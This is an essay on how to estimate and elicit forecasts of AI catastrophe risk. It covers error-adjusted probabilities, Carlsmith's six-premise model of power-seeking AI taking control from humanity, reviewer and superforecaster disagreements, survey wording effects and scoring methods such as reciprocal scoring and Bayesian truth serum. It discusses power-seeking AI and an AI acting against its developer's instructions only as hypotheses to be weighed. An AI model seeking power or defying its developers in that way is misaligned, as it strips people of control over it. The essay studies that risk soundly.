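The AI Futures Project's date of February 2027 is conditional on its model being right. Any calculated probability is likewise conditional on the calculation being right, so a forecaster has to allow for the chance of error when turning it into a credence.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to do this for disasters that scientists judge extremely unlikely. Let X be the disaster, and let A be the claim that the argument about it is sound, meaning that its theory, model and arithmetic are all good enough for the purpose. The argument gives only P(X | A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound. The credence a person needs is P(X):

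P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the chance of some AI disaster at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 10%. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The risk is about one in a thousand, or a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the disaster happens, the most likely explanation is a mistake in the argument rather than one-in-a-million bad luck. Refining the argument until it gives a risk of one in a billion, or even zero, would hardly change the total.

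The same step lowers very high probabilities. If an argument puts the risk of disaster at 99.9999%, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and the risk would then be 90%, the overall risk is 0.999999 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 99.9%. This raises the chance of avoiding disaster from one in a million to about one in a thousand. Someone who thinks the argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 30% if it were, gets an overall risk of about 86%.

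Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed barely changes a moderate estimate. Suppose an argument implies a 10% risk but has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the risk is 20% when the argument is flawed, the overall estimate is 10.1%. The correction therefore matters most to people who are nearly certain of disaster or safety.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often careful work contains serious errors. One statistical model implies that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is higher. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11%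 of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

A mistaken model can do more damage than an arithmetic error. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Longer arguments offer more opportunities for error. One safety study of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance that it would destroy the Earth below two in a billion for each year of operation. The study's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate itself. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap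 in the argument. It used the survival of planets and stars as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that observers can only find themselves where planets have survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion a year.

As that case illustrates, a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw is no reason to expect disaster. P(X | not A) should be roughly the credence a person would have in X if they had never heard the argument. This may be very small for a particle collider, but for AI it depends on broad priors, about which people disagree widely.

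The method's main weakness is that both new inputs are largely guesses. In the one-in-a-million example, lowering the assumed risk if the argument is flawed from 10% to 0.1% reduces the answer from one in a thousand to about one in 90,000. Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are usually out of reach, but argue that crude ones are still better than assuming an argument can't be wrong. They also applied the method to their own paper, using an example in which the method raises an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is mistaken and the original figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, or 100 times the original.

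The best remedy for a possible error in one argument is to have other, independent arguments. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that sure that an argument contains no mistake. But the safety paper Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings gave several arguments. Accepted physics implies that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably stay electrically charged, and cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If they didn't stay charged either, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

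If three arguments each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. Arguments about AI are seldom this independent, because they tend to share assumptions about how AI will develop.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Estimates of catastrophe from AI rest more on judgment than on physics, and many of them multiply the probabilities of a series of steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070 without anyone intending it. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them succeed. He defined an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically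 reduces how good humanity's future can be.

Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
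| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was most doubtful about premises 3 and 5. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training against it. And $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human control.

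The total is low mainly because it is the product of six uncertain steps' probabilities. Even if each step is 90% likely, the product is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so a person who finds every premise very likely should still think the conclusion only slightly more likely than not.

The product is also a lower bound, because it leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. If A in the formula now means that all six premises hold, the 5% is the first term and this addition is the second.

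Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable. When he used low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, a revision he later discussed in his essay on predictable updating. He had also been considering a higher figure for premise 5, because AI that can do $1 trillion of damage may well be able to do much worse. Doubling that figure to 80% would by itself bring the total to 10%.

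### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagreed

Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates. Their overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's one in five million to more than 77%, given by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe. The median was about 3%. Their instructions, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for rough probabilities even though the premises were imprecise, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of them. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment also put the premises to a group of superforecasters. The table shows their median answers, with figures from some of the reviewers, including the philosopher David Wallace, for comparison.

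| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to make safe | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
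| Anonymous reviewer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that people would build powerful systems and find them hard to make safe, but much less confident that the systems would then do great damage or take over. Their 40% for the last premise is partly an ethical judgment about whether a world run by AI would be worse. Without that premise, their medians still imply only about a 0.5% chance that humanity loses power, compared with Carlsmith's 5.4%.

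Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such systems by 2070, while the anonymous reviewer expected them but thought people would prevent serious damage. If premise 1 became certain, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 20% and the reviewer's only to 2.2%. AI has progressed so quickly since these estimates that Wallace's 10% for that premise now looks far too low. An estimate broken into steps is easier to correct than a single total because others can see which step new evidence affects.

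Thorstad's total is extremely low mainly because he gave two of the premises probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5%. A total that low requires great trust in one's own analysis. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and Carlsmith's 5% would be right in that case, the risk is about 0.05%, or 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. On the same assumption, the chance of being wrong would have to be below four in a million to keep the risk under twice his figure.

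### Whether multiplying steps biases the result

Soares thinks that splitting a risk into steps and multiplying their probabilities makes estimates too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If their answers drift towards 50% at each of n steps, the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from how Carlsmith had divided up the question.

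The problem is worst when the steps share a cause. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of the stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Surviving the early stages would be evidence that Trump was a strong candidate, so the later stages should then have looked much easier.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling advanced AI is very hard, in which case each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening. If control is easy, each step has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. The correct probability that all six happen is 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶, or 27%. The first step has a 50% chance, but once the earlier steps have happened, the second has an 82% chance, the third 89% and each of the others about 90%.

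People find it hard to adjust this much, and Soares suspected that he had not adjusted enough himself. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for the six premises multiplied to 69%, and he thought both totals were too low. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, although his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products.

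Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying the probabilities is right. The skill is in dividing an argument where its uncertainties are separate and making any shared cause its own premise. He thought that how hard AI is to make safe has little to do with when it arrives or how well society responds. He added that estimating a conclusion's probability directly can hide how many things the conclusion depends on.

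Carlsmith's three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also came to about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he was used to thinking about the original six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

Soares is right about the direction of the bias, but that bias explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Changing the number of steps moved Soares's own estimate by only eight points. The gap between their estimates of 5% and 77% comes mostly from different beliefs about AI, as Soares acknowledged.

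A list of separate routes to disaster creates the opposite bias. If a forecaster gives 50% to each of n independent routes, the chance that at least one of them happens is (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, or 98% for six routes. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the forecaster can always raise the total by thinking of more routes. But if all ten share a cause and would happen together or not at all, the total is only 10%.

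For this reason, Soares was not reassured when Carlsmith restated the argument in terms of survival and got a 95% chance of survival. In that version, humanity is safe if any one of the premises fails. Soares offered an argument in which survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without all three. If it had a 20% chance when at least one was missing, its total chance would be 22.5% + 0.2 × 77.5%, or 38%.

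A person who gives a middling probability to each step can estimate a low or a high risk overall, depending on whether the steps are all needed for disaster or all needed for survival. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the risk both ways and looking for the reason if the answers conflict.

### Possibilities nobody has listed

An estimate built from premises or routes covers only what somebody has thought of. Early industrialists could not weigh the risk of warming the planet because they did not know it existed. Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, a book on the philosophy of decision-making, call this limited awareness and regard radical new technology as a prime example. Awareness can grow when people discover an outcome that was not on their list, or when they find that a listed outcome covers several that differ in important ways. For instance, "Humans keep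 control of AI" could mean control by elected governments or by one dictator.

A forecaster can add "something else" to a list of possibilities and reserve some probability for it. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this entry can stand for whatever the forecaster suspects they have left out, but not for every possibility they have missed, because nobody can form an idea of that whole set. People already reason with vague categories like this, for example when someone deciding whether to cycle to work considers the chance of "some unusual road incident".

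Steele and Stefánsson propose one constraint on the size of the reserve. If people expect only to become more aware, and not to reason worse, their credence today should equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. Suppose someone planning a beach trip gives sun 40%, cloud 40% and any other weather 20%. If they expect, on average, to give other weather 30% once they have worked out what it might be, they should give it 30% now. This extends the averaging rule for ordinary evidence to possibilities a person cannot yet describe.

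The constraint doesn't determine how large the reserve should be. A person can coherently keep 2%, 20% or 40% for other weather, as long as they don't expect the figure to rise or fall on average. Past experience gives some guidance, since people have more reason to expect surprises when a situation is new, complex or similar to one in which they overlooked something. A forecaster could count how often earlier lists of possibilities left out what happened, but would have to choose which lists to count, and AI may not resemble the subjects of those lists.

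There is also no general rule for changing the other probabilities when a new possibility comes to mind. One proposal is to keep them in the same proportions, so that if one possibility was twice as likely as another, it still is. Steele and Stefánsson give a counterexample in which someone wonders whether their partner and a friend are having an affair or are just friends, and then realizes that the two may be meeting to plan a surprise party. The new explanation makes an affair less likely relative to friendship, so the proportions should change.

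Cotra, for example, held back 10% of her probability in case all her biological anchors were too low. She chose the figure by judgment, and it did not protect against her largest error, which was about how fast algorithms would improve.

To estimate risk, a forecaster has to judge both how likely and how dangerous the unlisted scenarios are. Suppose the listed scenarios carry a 5% risk of catastrophe on average, and the forecaster gives the unlisted ones a 20% probability. If the unlisted scenarios are equally dangerous, the total risk stays at 5%. If their risk is 30%, the total doubles to 10%, and if they are all safe, it falls to 4%.

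Steele and Stefánsson imagine a policymaker who expects the unforeseen effects of cooling the planet artificially to be bad, because past technologies have disrupted nature and society in ways nobody foresaw. With AI, unknown possibilities give people reasons for both fear and hope. Carlsmith thought that the largest category of ways for an AI to gain decisive power might be methods nobody can yet think of. But he also suspected that detailed visions of the future like his own are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had considered. Soares thinks catastrophe is likely, and he places most of his hope in some surprise he has not thought of.

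## Asking for forecasts that cannot be scored in time

Most of the numbers in these corrections, such as the chance that an argument is flawed or the probability set aside for unlisted possibilities, are estimates people give when asked. Those estimates can't be checked against outcomes for decades, and rewording the question can change them more than most evidence would. Researchers have studied how large this wording effect is and looked for ways to score the estimates without waiting for outcomes.

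### Dates for tasks and dates for occupations

The research group AI Impacts surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it invited everyone it could contact who had recently published at five leading conferences or in one journal, about 20,000 researchers. The invitation gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to reply. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, 2,778 people took part, about 15% of those invited.

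*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a survey in which AI Impacts asked comparable groups, in different words, when machines will outperform people at everything. It asked one group when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another when such machines could do the same for every occupation. The groups were comparable because each respondent saw a random selection of the questions.

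| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by, in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates differ, but they point to differences in what came before each question. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

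*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the simpler explanation that the date for occupations depends on economic deployment as well as capability. That contradicts the survey, because both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have made the same mistake as the review despite the instruction.

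The form of the question affected the forecasts too. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. For tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the gap is already present in the raw answers. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median respondent said 20. When asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%, and it reached 50% only when the question gave 40 years.

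AI Impacts also made a less direct estimate by asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they entered it, then extending that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years.

Grace and colleagues turned thousands of answers into one date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Adamczewski instead gave tasks and occupations equal weight and took the median, which put the chance of full automation at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He wanted a single result because readers were choosing between the date for tasks and the date for occupations. Of seven articles he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. His worry was justified, but a blended date of 2073 hides that two nearly equivalent questions got answers a lifetime apart. He also recommended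 showing how much respondents disagreed, which is more useful. The middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Comparisons between the surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves because the wording stayed the same, so its effects should largely cancel out. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved earlier by 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates for tasks, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner, though they are poor evidence of when it will come.

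The questions about extinction produced smaller differences but a clearer inconsistency. One group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. But the median was 5% for the broader question and 10% for the narrower one. The medians exaggerate the difference because people favor round numbers. On the broader question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, compared with 51% on the narrower one, and that small shift doubled the median.

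### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it questioned the public. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn becomes president of the United States. They then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%, and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

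The Institute changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which caused the drop. A percentage scale leads people to give whole numbers between 1 and 99, while examples about lightning strikes and presidents lead them to give odds of one in millions. A follow-up could separate the two effects by asking for percentages after rare examples and for odds after common ones, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

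Critics of the AI Impacts survey have used this result to suggest that researchers who say 5% may mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant tiny numbers. If the critics were right, more thought should have lowered the estimates, but researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

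These are good reasons to think that most AI researchers who wrote 5% did not mean one in a million, but they do not show that 5% is a stable belief. The Institute did not try the odds format on specialists or superforecasters. Specialists had given a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and superforecasters had given 0.38%. The odds format divided the public's answer by 750,000. If it divided the specialists' answer by only 750, their 3% would still become 1 in 25,000.

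The lower figure is not necessarily more careful just because people had seen examples first. A figure as low as 1 in 30 million requires great trust in one's own analysis, as Thorstad's did, and few members of the public can have had grounds for that. More likely, most had no particular number in mind and constructed one from cues in the question. Someone collecting such estimates could show each answer both as a percentage and as a ratio, so that a person who writes 5% also sees "1 in 20", and let people revise their answers until they accept both.

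### A predicted vote reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the first report from a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and skilled forecasters. The panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid version, it would outcompete any human software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

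The Institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute's announcement, presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, and Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* repeated that claim.

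Readers objected that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Let p be a panelist's credence in rapid progress, a the share of the panel they expect to recognize it if it happens, and b the share they expect to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Their best prediction of the vote is:

Expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

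Panelists with very different beliefs can then give the same answer:

| Credence in rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it if it doesn't | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

Only the middle row, which assumes an infallible panel, supports the headline. The formula also assumes that panelists gave the answer the scoring rule rewarded. The Institute planned to score answers by squared error, which makes the average of the possible votes the best answer. Under absolute error, the panelist in the first row should have answered 15%, the more likely of the two votes. Some panelists probably skipped this calculation and gave their own probability of rapid progress, as at least one later said he had done. Nobody can now work back from 23% to what the panel believed.

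The Institute corrected the wording in its report but defended the question. It wanted forecasts that it could score in 2030, and no measurement will show which scenario came true. It also argued that a vote of the whole panel is more reliable than the judgment of any one member, who might insist on "rapid" whatever happens. Both points have merit, but they justify adding a question about the vote, not dropping the one about probability. Critics proposed asking for a plain probability first, and then for the share of the panel that would agree if the panelist turned out to be right.

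The three scenarios were also a problem because a panelist who expected less progress than the slow one described still had to count that future as "slow". The average of 28% for that option therefore covers everything from a modest advance to none at all. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the Institute asked the panel for timelines for the rapid scenario in the spring of 2026.

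### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The Institute's question about the vote came from a wider body of work on replacing an outcome with other people's judgments. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed a version for questions that will never resolve or will resolve too late. It works like this:

1. An organizer recruits people with good records on resolved questions and splits them into two teams that cannot communicate.
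2. The members of each team research the question and share what they find with one another.
3. Each member submits a forecast, knowing that the prize depends on how close it is to the median forecast of the other team.
4. The organizer pays more for a smaller squared distance, and uses the median of all the forecasts as the answer.

Nobody's pay depends on the truth, so the method must give people some other reason to look for it. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Once all three have settled on one of these numbers, none of them gains by changing alone.

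But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, only an answer of 500 million can win, so they have to do the research themselves to find out what she will say. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on when they must agree without talking. The argument works only if careful research leads everyone to the same number, which is much more plausible for a death toll than for the risk from AI.

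Karger and colleagues also allow for people who care about being right. Let θ be the truth, f a person's forecast and m the average forecast of the others. The weight α measures how much the person cares about accuracy, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. Leaving aside the cost of effort, the person wants to make this as large as possible:

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)²

The best forecast is a weighted average of what the person expects the truth to be and what they expect the others to say:

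f = (α × expected θ + π × expected m) / (α + π)

If everyone's research is unbiased, a person's best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the others' average, so they report what they believe. A larger prize makes more research worthwhile, which brings everyone's forecasts closer to the truth.

To test the incentive, Karger and colleagues surveyed 1,479 members of the public online in early June 2021, and analyzed the answers of the 1,284 who passed their quality checks. The participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win $100 for accuracy, another could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win it only in a random draw. The figures below measure error relative to the control group's average, so lower is better:

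| Group | Median error of central forecasts | Median error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People paid to match other forecasters did about as well on central forecasts as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than the control group. On the full range, which included each person's 5% and 95% points, those paid for accuracy did slightly better than those paid to match, and the difference was statistically significant. This is a small reason for caution with AI forecasts, because much of the argument about AI concerns unlikely extremes.

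The experiment shows that the prospect of matching good forecasters makes people try about as hard as the prospect of being right. But the case was favorable. The superforecasters they had to match were forecasting less than four weeks ahead and were the most accurate group, so matching them was bound to bring people closer to the truth.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The second study by Karger and colleagues was closer to the conditions that forecasters of AI face. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how many fewer would die under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives,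 and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save the fewest.

Karger and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the method gives stable answers. Later research supported part of the ranking, such as the low rating for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' rating of stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, although they had considered a stricter version than most real ones.

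The death toll is a better check because it has a known answer. The pooled median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by 29 September. A forecast of 300,000 for 2021 would have been much closer to the truth than the median, but would have earned a smaller prize because it was so far from everyone else's. The teams were separate, but they had read the same epidemiological models and news, so they could agree closely and still all be wrong.

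The formula for the best forecast shows how the incentive makes this worse. Suppose a forecaster puts some AI risk at 40% but expects everyone else to say 10%. If the prize matters four times as much to her as accuracy, she should report (40% + 4 × 10%)/5, or 16%. Doubling the prize lowers that to about 13%. A bigger prize encourages more effort from people who trust their colleagues and more conformity from people who don't. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 study, 12 of the 19 forecasters who replied said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%.

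Private information raises a similar difficulty. If a forecaster has found something that the other team won't know, she has a better chance of winning the prize if she ignores it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument doesn't apply to evidence that a company keeps private. Someone who had read the redacted parts of METR's report on Anthropic would know things that the other team could not find by searching, and would do best to forecast without using them.

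For AI, the choice of whose forecasts to predict may determine the answer in advance. People paid to match the median superforecaster on extinction from AI by 2100 should say 0.38%, and people paid to match the median AI specialist should say 3%. Doing this well would show that they understood the group they were predicting, but it wouldn't resolve the eightfold difference between the groups. In the Institute's tournament on existential risk, the participants most worried about AI also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. Those participants could still be right about the danger itself.

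The method is better suited to identifying careful forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with predictions of other forecasters' judgments, including which questions they find informative and which explanations they find insightful. Other researchers look for skilled forecasters by comparing individuals with the crowd. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that such comparisons can identify them before any question resolves, and *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* notes that the comparisons avoid the noise that chance outcomes add to a score. Both approaches depend on the crowd being roughly right, so they will undervalue the rare person who notices what everyone else has missed.

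### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, designed a payment that doesn't push people towards the majority. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer then earns a score that depends on whether it was more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(actual share who gave it / predicted share)

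Suppose everyone in a survey predicts that 20% of respondents will say they expect AGI by 2035, but 30% say so. Each person who said yes scores ln(30/20), or 0.41, and each person who said no scores ln(70/80), or −0.13. Respondents earn a separate score for predicting the shares accurately.

The method rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is some evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 should estimate that view to be more common than someone who doesn't expect it would. They should therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate how common the view is, so giving their true opinion has the best expected score. The proof requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and reason correctly from them. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

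People with minority views can score well under this rule, which is its main advantage over reciprocal scoring. But it rewards sincerity, and a sincere answer about AGI can still be badly wrong. It would help most with people who have a reason to misstate their views, such as employees of AI companies who worry about sounding alarmist or disloyal.

### Near-term events that bear on long-term risks

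Instead of paying for agreement, an organizer can look for events that will resolve soon and would change people's minds about the distant question. The forecaster gives three probabilities: that the near-term event E will happen, that the long-term outcome H will happen if E does, and that H will happen if E doesn't. Call them q, a and b. Then:

P(H) = qa + (1 − q)b

Expected size of the change = 2q(1 − q) × |a − b|

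The second line follows from the first. If E happens, the credence moves by (1 − q)(a − b), and if it doesn't, by q(a − b) in the other direction. Each movement has size q(1 − q)|a − b| when weighted by its probability, so the expected size of the movement is 2q(1 − q)|a − b|.

In an invented example, H is an AI system causing the deaths of more than 5% of humanity before 2100. E is an AI system causing more than $10 billion of damage before 2031 by acting against its developer's instructions. A forecaster gives these figures:

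| | Probability | Risk of H afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | 20% | 15% | +8 points |
| E does not happen | 80% | 5% | −2 points |

The risk today is 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5%, or 7%. The expected change is zero, as the averaging rule requires, but the average size of the change, ignoring direction, is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. If the forecaster had said 10% when asked directly, at least one of the four estimates (20%, 15%, 5% and 10%) would have to change. Conditional questions can therefore be used to check whether a forecaster's estimates are consistent before anything resolves.

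Size alone can be a misleading guide to which question is best. Consider another event with only a 2% chance of happening, which would raise the risk from 7% to 50%. If it didn't happen, the risk would fall to about 6.1%. The expected size of the change is only 1.7 points, so this question looks about half as good as the first. The expected squared change gives the opposite ranking:

Expected squared change = q(1 − q)(a − b)²

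This equals the expected fall in uncertainty, as Augenblick and Rabin use the term. Uncertainty about H starts at 0.07 × 0.93, or 0.065. The first question would reduce it by 0.0016 on average, or 2.5%. The second would reduce it by 0.0038 on average, or 5.8%, because it offers a small chance of learning a great deal.

Squared changes also add up across several questions, while sizes don't. Let F be an enforceable international limit on AI development before 2035, and extend the example into a tree:

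| Branch | Probability | Risk of H |
|---|---|---|
| E, then F | 10% | 8% |
| E, no F | 10% | 22% |
| No E, then F | 8% | 2.3% |
| No E, no F | 72% | 5.3% |

The average is still 7%, and the expected size of the total change is still 3.2 points. That measure doesn't reflect the information from F, even though F would determine whether the forecast after E is 8% or 22%. The squared measure rises from 0.0016 to 0.0026, so the two questions together remove about 4% of the uncertainty.

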